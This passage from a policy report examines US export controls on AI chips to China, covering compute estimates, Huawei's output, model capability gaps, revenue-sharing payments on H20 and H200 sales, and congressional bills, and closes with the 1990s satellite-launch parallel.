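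| Main fear about start-ups | American money and advice will help Chinese developers | An American owner will take over Chinese technology and staff |

The headquarters test is easier to apply than the Chinese test, because a seller can usually find out where a company and its parent are based. It is also easier to avoid by moving. Under the Chinese test, founders cannot tell how long a company must have been abroad, or how much it must have rebuilt there, before Beijing stops treating it as Chinese.

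Some American rules also depend on origin. The foreign direct product rule, for example, covers some foreign-made chips because they were made with American technology. US officials have also reopened completed deals. In 2020 they ordered ByteDance to give up the American business it had built on its 2017 purchase of the video app Musical.ly. The dispute ended in January 2026 with a joint venture in which ByteDance kept 19.9 per cent.

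Chambers finds that the larger difference is in procedure, because Congress published its reasons for acting against TikTok and the Supreme Court heard the company's challenge. But Congress had passed a special law for that case. In ordinary investment reviews, American courts cannot overturn the President's finding that a deal threatens national security, although a 2014 appeals court ruling entitles companies to see and respond to the unclassified evidence. Chinese law lets companies submit explanations during a review but not contest the result in court.

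Under the headquarters test, a chip seller could treat Manus as Singaporean while it was based in Singapore. Now that its parent is in Beijing, a seller needs a US licence to supply it with advanced AI chips. Anthropic's ban on Chinese-controlled customers should also cut it off from Claude, one of the models Manus used when it launched.

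## Whether chip restrictions hold Chinese AI companies back

Supporters of chip controls argue that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, which leads them to train weaker models or serve fewer customers and so reduces China's military or economic gains from AI. There is good evidence that Chinese companies are short of computing power. It is harder to show how much this weakens their models, and hardest to show any effect on the Chinese military.

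### How much computing power each country has

By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Google's share at the equivalent of about 5 million H100 chips, roughly a quarter of the total, which implies a world total of about 20 million.

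China had about a tenth of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into the country through 2025, or roughly a third of China's computing power. That implies a total of about 2 million, not much more than the 1.7 million that OpenAI alone was using. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share of the world's AI computing power at 11 per cent, measured in gigawatts. This agrees with the figure of a tenth, but both rest on Epoch AI's data, so neither independently confirms the other.

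The estimate of smuggled chips ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and that uncertainty alone means China's total could be between 1.6 million and 2.9 million. The total also excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, because it counts chips by owner.

US controls explain much, but not all, of this gap. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* also cites limited capital, noting that Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, far less per year than each of the largest American cloud companies spends. Still, sellers had asked BIS to license 3.4 million chips for China, which suggests that demand went well beyond what Chinese companies received, although a licence request does not commit anyone to buy. Beijing also kept out some of the chips that Chinese companies did not receive.

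The controls also worked by weakening the chips that China could buy. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* cites an estimate that Nvidia sold a million H20s in 2024. In total processing performance (TPP), those chips equal only about 150,000 H100s, though they equal rather more when used to run models that answer users' questions.

### What Huawei can add

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 of its Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, while Nvidia's sales rise from 4.5 million to 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster. In H100-equivalents, the estimates for 2026 are 880,000 for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia, so Huawei would produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power, or 6 per cent at the end of the range most favourable to it.

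Epoch AI reached the 2026 figure by working out how much memory Huawei could get. The best AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. The United States restricted sales of HBM to China in December 2024, and Chinese factories have only begun to make it in quantity.

| Ascend model | Estimated units in 2026 | Source of the memory |
|---|---|---|
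| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that Chinese factories can supply |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled earlier |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese HBM, its output would stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

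These estimates rely on a press report for the number of 950PRs and on an uncertain split between the other models. Huawei's output is also only part of China's, because Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu and others make AI chips too. But comparing chips by their specifications overstates Huawei's performance, because its software gets less out of each chip.

Adding 880,000 would increase China's stock by more than 40 per cent in a single year, but Nvidia's 23 million would more than double the world's stock over the same period. If only these two companies' new chips are counted, China's share of the world's stock would fall from a tenth to about 7 per cent.

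### How far Chinese models trail

In May the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI scores each model's ability and each task's difficulty, and the model's chance of success depends on the difference between the two scores. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, a difference that multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 14. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

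The model was only about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the chip controls, so it has an interest in the result. But it chose its tests before seeing the results, and two of them were not public, so a developer is less likely to have trained on their questions.

In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models in tests of web-page coding. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

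In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) compared K3 on two indexes and got quite different results. The Artificial Analysis index leans towards everyday office and coding tasks. Epoch AI's index combines many tests and gives more credit for hard ones.

| Measure | Chinese model | Months behind | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 | The tester has an interest in the result |
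| Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3 | 1.2–1.6 | Agent and short coding tasks make up 58 per cent of it |
| Epoch AI's index | Kimi K3 | 4.4–5.3 | An early score from a handful of tests |
| Epoch AI's index, fitted trend | Best Chinese models over time | 6.1 | A smooth line hides sudden jumps |
| Time to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview | Future Moonshot or Zhipu model | 6.6–12.5 | A forecast |

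Small percentage gaps between models can mislead, because scores bunch together on tests where every good model gets nearly full marks. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index found a difference of 2.7 per cent between the best American and Chinese models. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 got 90 per cent on a well-known set of science questions and GPT-5.5 got 96, but on an unpublished test of translating programs into other languages, they got 44 and 78.

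The gap between Chinese and US models has not clearly grown since the controls began. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. Most of the best openly published models are Chinese, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* cites a UK AI Security Institute estimate that open models lag by four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. Opinion has recently become more pessimistic about China's progress. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months.

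Nobody knows how large the gap between American and Chinese models would have been without the controls, so a steady gap does not show that they failed. Some of China's AI capability also comes from the United States. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates what China could do with its own chips, staff and data from what it gets through smuggled chips, distillation and espionage. The usual measures of the gap combine the two. They also cover only released models, and American laboratories have been holding back their strongest ones.

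### What Chinese developers say about shortages

The most useful statement comes from *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), in which DeepSeek's own researchers wrote that their model knew less about the world than the leading closed models "due to fewer total training FLOPs", meaning less computation. They also admitted that it often needed longer answers, and so more chip time per question, to match the quality of Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro. Their next paper, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), reports a similar pattern, with V4 matching the best closed models on many reasoning tests but trailing them on academic knowledge. A shortage of training compute should produce roughly this pattern, since a model picks up most of its facts in the long first stage of training. A company has little reason to invent a weakness in a technical paper, though it may prefer to blame its chips rather than its methods.

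Shortages are even clearer in how many customers the companies can serve. Geo News (2026) reports that DeepSeek charged up to 12 times more for V4 Pro than for the smaller V4 Flash because of "constraints in high-end compute capacity", and expected the price to fall once Huawei delivered more chips. *US-Chinese AI model*, Observatorio Global UDLAP's summary of a South China Morning Post article, reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because it lacked computing power. It also reports that Fedasiuk, who thinks China has caught up in model quality, believes the controls slow its expansion.

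Executives' speeches are weaker evidence. In January 2026 senior figures from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu warned that China had little chance of overtaking the leading American AI companies, and cited the chip controls. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026) reports that one analyst suggested they were lobbying Beijing to let them buy Nvidia chips.

These shortages do less commercial damage than they otherwise would, because Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models. A bank in Brazil, for example, can run Moonshot's Kimi K3 on its own Nvidia chips, so the model still gains a user even though Moonshot loses the subscription.

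### Why better methods help both sides

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated that the computation needed for a given ability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, matching a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, as Grok 4 was, would take about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations two years later, only three or four times what DeepSeek used for V3. Chip controls can therefore delay Chinese companies in reaching a particular ability, but not for long.

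More efficient methods also help companies that face no chip restrictions. Suppose an American developer has 100,000 chips and a Chinese one has 10,000. If both adopt a method that halves the computation needed, the Chinese company can do what used to take 20,000 chips and the American company can do what used to take 200,000. The American company can still do ten times as much.

This also gives a rough way to turn a shortage of compute into a lag in months:

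lag = 12 × ln(k) ÷ ln(g)

Here k is the ratio of the American developer's compute to the Chinese developer's, and g is the factor by which the American developer's effective compute grows each year. If methods improve but the compute used in training runs stays the same, g is 6. If that compute also grows fivefold a year, its average rate since 2020, g is 30.

| Compute disadvantage (k) | Lag if only methods improve | Lag if training runs also grow |
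|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 months | 2 months |
| 4 times | 9 months | 5 months |
| 10 times | 15 months | 8 months |

A developer with a tenth of the compute can therefore be only eight months behind, so a short lag does not prove that the controls do nothing. But Anthropic says it trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so training runs may not be growing as fast as they did. If so, a tenfold disadvantage in compute should produce a lag of more than a year, and Chinese developers are doing better than expected given their chips. Distillation could be part of the reason.

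The formula assumes that both companies know the same methods. But DeepSeek publishes much of what it learns, while OpenAI and Anthropic publish less, so American companies may learn more from Chinese companies than Chinese companies learn from them. The sixfold figure is an average across developers, and it cannot show whether a scarcity of chips has made Chinese engineers more inventive.

### What reaches the Chinese military

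Procurement records show that Chinese military units want AI models and, at least in the past, bought American chips. In October 2025, Reuters reported that it had seen a dozen People's Liberation Army tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. It also found that military-linked institutes had cited restricted Nvidia chips in patents filed as late as June 2025, but it could not tell whether the institutes had obtained the chips before the controls took effect.

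*Silicon Twist* (Fedasiuk, Elmgren and Lu, 2022) examined 24 public contracts from 2020 and found 97 AI chips, nearly all American-designed, which would fill about 12 servers. Controls that keep millions of chips out of China can hardly stop a military from getting a few dozen, and a unit that wants DeepSeek can download it.

Tenders are limited evidence because they record what a unit asked for, not whether it worked, and because the most sensitive purchases are secret. If chip controls do hold the military back, they are more likely to do so in work that needs large-scale computing power, such as running thousands of AI agents at once, and public records contain almost no information about such work.

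Hacking is one militarily useful skill that outsiders can measure. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The best American models, tested with their safeguards off, took full control in 20 of the 41 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. On a simulated company network, K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, though it finished the whole attack once in ten tries. These preliminary results show a wider gap in hacking than in everyday tasks, but they don't show that a lack of chips caused it.

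### Whether the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

Critics argue that the controls gave Huawei a protected market, and Huawei does have one. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* quotes Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang as saying that in China "we have now dropped to zero".

Huawei is also getting help with its software, long its weakest point. Epoch AI recounts that DeepSeek once tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete the run, even with Huawei's engineers on site. In June, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported that the chips had since handled the later refinement of a DeepSeek model but still struggled with full training. On 2 December, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (TechNode, 2026) reported that DeepSeek had published the code it uses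 to run its models for customers on Ascend chips. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) describe this as a trade, because Huawei has no leading AI laboratory to prove its chips and DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs". They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028.

US limits on Nvidia's chips send customers to Huawei, but limits on chipmaking machines and memory stop Huawei from meeting their demand. "Their problem is they can't get the volume," the consultant Paul Triolo said of Chinese AI developers, in comments carried by Egypt Independent. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate that Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend chip, compared with three at TSMC for similar chips.

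Much of the recent growth in Huawei's chip output also depended on dies made abroad. The Decoder's *Huawei’s AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* cites an estimate that Huawei had stockpiled 2.9 million processor dies made by TSMC, despite the controls. Using up a stockpile raises output for a year or two without improving Chinese factories. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, projects that the best American chips will go from five times as powerful as Huawei's to 17 times by 2027.

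None of this settles what the controls caused, because China was trying to replace foreign chips long before October 2022. Huawei released the first version of its Ascend software in 2018. Since 2025 Beijing has also told companies to avoid Nvidia's chips, so a Chinese company that buys Ascend chips may be responding to the US controls, to Beijing's instructions or to both. No similar country wanted its own chips just as badly and could still buy Nvidia's, so a fair comparison isn't possible.

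The chip limits have probably helped Huawei's sales and software, but less than the limits on chipmaking machines and memory have hurt its output. That could change if Chinese memory factories grow as planned. Li (2026) reports in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* that DeepSeek plans to train its next big model mainly on Huawei's chips. A successful run would show that Huawei can support frontier training, but not whether the controls helped it get there sooner.

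## How governments weighed security against sales

The US government made six big decisions on AI chip sales between January 2025 and November 2026, not counting the Gulf deals. Three tightened the rules and three loosened them. Officials made most of these decisions before anyone had good evidence of how the controls affected Chinese companies. They also once gave opposite accounts of the same chip within four months.

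### Quotas for most of the world

The Biden administration released the AI Diffusion Rule a week before it left office. The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted to keep the largest training clusters in places with a low risk of diversion, while letting other countries buy enough chips for ordinary uses. It therefore sorted countries into three groups. The table converts the rule's TPP limits into H200s.

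| Group | Examples | What a buyer could get |
|---|---|---|
| 18 close partners | Britain, Germany, Japan, Taiwan | Chips without a licence, if the buyer and its ultimate parent had their headquarters in the group and accepted the security terms |
| Most other countries | Poland, Switzerland, India, Malaysia | About 1,700 H200s a year per buyer without a licence, then licences within a quota of about 50,000 per country for 2025–27 |
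| Arms-embargoed countries and Macau | China, Russia | Nothing new, as the existing restrictions stayed |

A data-centre company in the middle group could get far more, about 320,000 H200s by the end of 2027, if BIS approved its security. American cloud companies could also get approval to build in many countries, as long as they kept at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

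BIS was about right when it said the quotas would let the middle group develop "any AI models short of the frontier". A country's whole quota of chips, running at 40 per cent of peak speed, would have taken nearly ten months to train a model the size of Grok 4, and a country's companies would rarely pool all their chips. The quotas look small beside G42's licence of November 2025, which allowed one company more than two and a half times the basic quota for a country.

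The rule put only 10 of the European Union's 27 members in the top group, so Polish companies faced limits on buying chips that French companies did not, although both countries belong to the single market. The European Commission and Nvidia objected to the rule. Anthropic supported it and asked BIS to lower the number of chips a buyer could get without a licence.

When the Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, BIS said the rule had damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status", according to Kharon, a risk-research firm. The European complaints support this claim. BIS also said the rule would have "stifled American innovation", which is harder to assess because no company had to comply with its licence requirements.

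On the same day, BIS published guidance aimed at Huawei. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule, Issues Targeted Guidance* (2025) explains that Huawei's Ascend chips may have been made with American technology in breach of US rules, so anyone dealing with them might need BIS's permission. Officials were making American chips easier to buy abroad and Chinese chips riskier to buy. Eighteen months later, BIS nevertheless brought back licence requirements for Malaysia and four other countries that had been in the middle group.

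### The H20 and the 15 per cent

When the US government restricted the H20 in April 2025, it told Nvidia that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for stock it could no longer sell. In July officials said they would grant licences for the same chip. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the change to a trade deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets, and in August President Trump called the H20 obsolete.

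Trump also charged for the licences. He said he had asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for 20 per cent of the sales and settled for 15. AMD accepted similar terms for the MI308, its chip for the Chinese market.

The government never set up a working system to collect the payments Nvidia had promised. Nvidia told investors later that month that officials expected 15 per cent or more but had published no regulation requiring it. There was also little to collect, because Beijing was discouraging purchases. Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, so a 15 per cent share would have been about $7.5 million.

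### The H200 and the 25 per cent

The US government demanded a larger share of revenue when it allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 to China in December 2025. BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026) draws on transcripts of Huang's closed-door testimony to House committees, in which he said the administration had at one point proposed taking 50 per cent, he had countered with 15, and he finally accepted 25. He called the demand unusual but said Nvidia would comply if the government adopted it through proper procedures and applied it to the whole industry.

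This time the government used a tariff. BIS requires the chips to be tested in an American laboratory before they go to China. When they arrive from Taiwan for the test, the government collects a 25 per cent import duty, which Trump imposed in January 2026 under a law on imports that threaten national security. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) describes the detour as a way for the government to collect the money.

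Customs officers charge a 25 per cent tariff on the value declared at the border, so the amount paid can differ from 25 per cent of sales. If Nvidia declared $20,000 for a chip that it later sold for $30,000, it would pay $5,000, or 17 per cent of the sale price. The United States also normally refunds most of the duty on re-exported goods, so the scheme raises money only if that refund is unavailable, as it is for most of the recent security tariffs.

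The sums are modest either way. On the $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips that Nvidia sold to China in one quarter of 2026, the duty would come to at most $600 million, about what the federal government spends in 45 minutes. Nearly 580,000 H200s were licensed for China, according to BigGo Finance. If Nvidia had sold them all at $25,000 to $30,000 each, the Treasury would have received up to about $4 billion. In August, even as the first H200s were arriving, Nvidia forecast no data-centre revenue from China (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*). The payments probably mattered more politically than financially, because they gave Trump something to show for a sale that many in his party opposed.

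### Whether the payments are legal

Critics have raised two legal objections. The Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for considering a licence application, and the Constitution bars any "Tax or Duty" on articles "exported from any State".

The Act is a stronger basis than the Constitution for objecting to the H20 deal. A company that wanted to ship 10,000 H20s at $12,000 each would have owed $18 million in return for one licence. The government could reply that the payment depended on the sale, not the application, but Nvidia would not have got the licence without agreeing to pay. The constitutional objection is weaker than it first appears, because an H20 shipped directly from Taiwan to China has not been exported from any American state.

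The position is roughly reversed for the H200. BIS charges nothing for the licence, and Congress may tax imports, so on paper the government has avoided both problems. But the H200 does leave an American state on its way to China, and the tariff exempts chips meant for American data centres, research and several other domestic uses. The taxed chips are therefore largely those that are re-exported, so the tariff looks a lot like an export tax collected on import.

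In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court looked past the label on a harbour charge and struck it down for exports because it depended on the cargo's value and did not match the services the exporter used. A charge set as a percentage of a chip's price has the same defect. The government would argue that the H200 duty falls due on arrival, before any export begins, and that the president has broad powers over imports that affect security. A court could rule for either side, though the exemptions weaken the government's case.

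Courts probably won't have to decide whether the charge is legal. Nvidia is the obvious company to sue for a refund, but it needs the same government's goodwill to get its next licence. Rivals and taxpayers would struggle to show that the charge harmed them.

Even if revenue sharing is legal, it is open to a policy objection. A payment does not make a dangerous chip safer, and there is little reason to require a licence for a harmless one. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, warned in August 2025 that revenue sharing would give the government an incentive to approve sales.

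### Exporting whole AI systems

In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme for exporting American AI packages. Groups of companies propose a package that combines chips and servers, cloud services, data systems, models, security and applications. They name the countries they want to sell to and the help they need. If officials select the package, federal agencies can support it with loans, guarantees and diplomacy, but the companies must still obtain any required export licences.

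The Diffusion Rule grew out of the Biden administration's fear that too many chips would leave the United States, while the programme grew out of the Trump administration's fear that foreign governments would buy Chinese systems instead of American ones. The November 2026 rule fits the programme surprisingly well, because it favours American data-centre companies over local ones in countries such as Malaysia.

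The weak assumption is that a customer who takes American hardware will also take American models. A ministry in Nairobi could accept subsidised American servers and run a free Chinese model on them. The chipmaker would still make its sale, but the American model developer would gain nothing.

### The case for selling

Nvidia argues that the United States is best served when the world builds AI on American technology. In his statement to the Senate in December 2026, Huang added that America should get the most advanced chips first and more of them than anyone else. That position leaves room to sell older chips to China. He had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News.

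David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued for sales on strategic grounds in 2025. If Nvidia could not sell in China, Huawei would have one of the world's largest markets to itself and could use the revenue to improve its chips and compete with Nvidia in other countries. Selling China a slower American chip would take customers from Huawei without giving away the best technology. Sacks also stressed that most AI developers write programs for CUDA, Nvidia's system for controlling its chips, and that moving to Huawei's system takes time and money. While Chinese engineers work with CUDA, they are not improving Huawei's alternative.

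The weakest part of Nvidia's case is its claim that Chinese sales help pay for American research. In the financial year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia spent $12.9 billion on research and made a net profit of $72.9 billion, so it could have doubled its research budget without selling another chip in China. The argument is stronger for AMD, which spent about $6.5 billion on research in 2024 and made a profit of only $1.6 billion.

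### The case for refusing

At Huang's hearing, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

Think tanks and former officials have supplied more of the reasoning. In July 2025 about 20 of them, including Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, urged Lutnick to stop sales of the H20. They argued that the chip was far from obsolete because it ran trained models well and China was short of chips for that work. The Council on Foreign Relations argues more broadly that selling American chips to China would give up a growing advantage over Huawei.

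Their strongest point is that the 580,000 H200s BIS licensed equal, in total processing performance (TPP), two-thirds of Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's entire 2026 output. If all the chips had arrived, the United States would have added that much to China's supply with a single decision.

Supporters of denial also doubt that sales would slow Huawei, because if Beijing rations American chips, as it did with the H200, China can get Nvidia's chips now and still get Huawei's later. James wrote in August that it was already too late for Nvidia by the time the first H200s arrived.

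### Where the two sides disagree

Much of the dispute is about how soon China can make enough sufficiently good chips. If Huawei can meet Chinese demand by 2028, refusing to sell American chips gains the United States two years at most, and Nvidia permanently loses a market. If Chinese factories remain short of memory, the controls could hold for much longer. Official forecasts have been poor. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Epoch AI later estimated 800,000, though the two may not have counted chips in the same way, and many of the processors came from Huawei's stockpile of foreign-made ones. Current evidence still suggests that the shortage will be long.

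They also disagree about whether customers who depend on Nvidia will stay dependent. The evidence from China contradicts Sacks's view that they will. Chinese officials have steered companies away from Nvidia whenever they could, and DeepSeek is moving its work to Ascend chips. In December 2025 Sacks himself said that China was turning down the H200 because it wanted independence. Washington also benefits from dependence only if it can threaten to cut off supplies, and every such threat gives customers another reason to leave. Sacks's argument is stronger for countries such as Brazil or Kenya, which have no chip industry to protect and mainly want a reliable supplier.

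The hardest question is how much a lead of a few months is worth. Some supporters of denying China chips think that AI may soon do much of the work of improving AI. The leading country could then pull away quickly, and delaying China even briefly would matter enormously. Sacks wrote in August 2025 that predictions of such rapid progress had been wrong, and that several companies were staying close together. On that view, AI is an ordinary technology race, which the country with the most customers wins over a decade or more. Trade statistics cannot settle this disagreement, so two people can accept the same figures for Huawei's output and reach opposite conclusions about the H200.

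A government that cannot tell which side is right could still treat China and third countries as separate markets. Selling freely to trustworthy buyers in third countries achieves most of what Sacks wanted, and withholding chips from China gives up relatively little while Beijing is limiting purchases anyway. But chips sold to third countries can be smuggled or rented to Chinese companies, which led to the changes of November 2026.

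### Who decided

Trump made the H20 and H200 decisions himself after talking to Nvidia's Jensen Huang, and BIS then wrote the licences or the rule. Congress had given the main powers to the Commerce Secretary, but in practice decisions made by others either took legal effect through Lutnick's department or stalled there.

The arguments inside the government became public after Nvidia's links with Megaspeed forced Huang's brief resignation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List "for months" (Lotz (2026), in *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*). A listing needs only a simple majority of the interagency committee, so the Pentagon, State and the Treasury (if it had a seat in this case) could have outvoted Commerce. Nobody has reported a vote. Even after a vote, however,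 BIS publishes the decisions and can leave a company off the list, as with DeepSeek.

Bessent also said that Trump had made it "very clear" that China should get no Nvidia chips above the H100. But Trump had approved the H200 eleven months earlier, and it has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 and over 40 per cent more memory bandwidth. Bessent may have meant to exclude only chips newer than the Hopper generation, which includes both. A week later he said that sales of older Nvidia chips to China needed no further restrictions, according to Associated Press' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

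Lutnick has not given a full public account. The New York Times reported that he had resisted tighter limits (Catalini and Rugaber, *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*, 2026). Trump partly defended him, suggesting he may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, and said he understood "both sides of it" (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026).

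The rule on remote access followed within days. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls it the first policy response to the scandal. Morrison Foerster reports that the rule also made it harder for foreign factories to process advanced chips from designers that BIS has not approved. That should help prevent a repeat of Huawei's stockpiling of processors from TSMC.

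BIS said in its own press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, which was extraordinary for an agency to announce. It seems to have been partly giving them credit and partly disclaiming responsibility. The Treasury is not among the departments that the Export Control Reform Act tells the Commerce Secretary to consult about the control lists. The arrangement was probably lawful, because the president can ask any department to draft a rule, but the Treasury has little experience of licensing chips. Treasury Secretary Bessent was also Washington's chief negotiator in the trade talks with China, so he had the most to lose if the truce collapsed while he was overseeing a rule that Beijing was bound to dislike. On the day the rule was released, Trump left for a trip on which he expected to meet Xi Jinping.

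### Bills to limit the president's discretion

Members of both parties want to write more of the policy into law. Senate Democrats pressed Trump on chip controls before he met Xi in September 2026 (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026), and the main bills have Republican sponsors. Three of these bills are now part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than 50 years.

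The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress a say over advanced chip exports. Senator Jim Banks first got it into the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) in July (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). A second measure in the package would make companies track their chips, and a third, the MATCH Act, would press allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking machines to China. Beijing called the package a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

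*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, the last senior lawmaker whose agreement the sponsors needed, gave it on the day of Huang's hearing. House leaders released the text of the defence bill on 8 December. In *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026), Chris McGuire, a Biden-era White House official, said the bill would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and oblige Commerce to require licences for remote access. He also said the sponsors had softened the MATCH Act. The bill still needed approval from the House, the Senate and the president. A year earlier, negotiators had dropped a chip measure from the defence bill at a late stage after Nvidia lobbied against it.

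The bill's ban on Blackwell exports to China would change little at first, since BIS has not licensed those chips for sale there. It would mainly stop Trump from offering them to Xi in a trade deal. If Trump signed the bill in December 2026, the ban would end in mid-2028, when Blackwell will be at least two generations old. BIS could still license the H200 case by case.

Congress's new say may also be weaker than it sounds. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January 2026 copied the procedure for arms sales, in which the president notifies Congress and lawmakers have a short time to pass a resolution against the sale. The president can veto the resolution, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Congress has never stopped an arms sale that way. In 2019 it passed resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump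 vetoed them and the Senate failed to override the vetoes. The notice might be more useful than the power to block a sale, because members would learn of a licence before the chips shipped.

Banks told a defence forum that over 60 per cent of Americans oppose sending the highest-end chips to China. But in the survey he was citing, 57 per cent supported strict limits on the most advanced chips and 36 per cent opposed them, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). A larger share, 64 per cent, wanted trade policy to put preventing a Chinese military advantage ahead of sales abroad.

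### The satellite launches of the 1990s

Washington had a similar argument about rockets 30 years ago. American companies wanted to launch commercial satellites on China's cheap Long March rockets. Presidents of both parties allowed it on the condition that the companies did not help China improve the rockets, because the same technology could improve its missiles.

In January 1995 a Chinese Long March rocket exploded while carrying a Hughes-built satellite, and Hughes helped the Chinese work out why. A Commerce Department official had approved the disclosures, but the State Department later ruled that they had required a State Department licence. In February 1996 another Long March crashed seconds after lift-off, destroying a Loral-built satellite and killing people near the launch site. Insurers wanted an independent review before they would cover more launches. Loral led the review, which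 included Hughes engineers, and Loral staff sent a draft of the findings to the Chinese without a licence.

The companies wanted the next rocket to work, which was a commercial and fairly innocent motive. But the Pentagon concluded in an assessment that they had harmed national security. In February 1998, President Clinton approved another Loral launch in China while the Justice Department was still investigating the company, even though the department's lawyers had warned that approval could hurt a prosecution. Loral's chairman, one of the Democratic Party's largest donors, denied any connection between his donations and the approval.

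Congress responded through that year's defence bill, which put commercial satellites under the State Department's stricter rules for weapons, instead of Commerce's control, from March 1999. Loral agreed to a $20 million penalty in a 2002 settlement. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, settled for $32 million in 2003.

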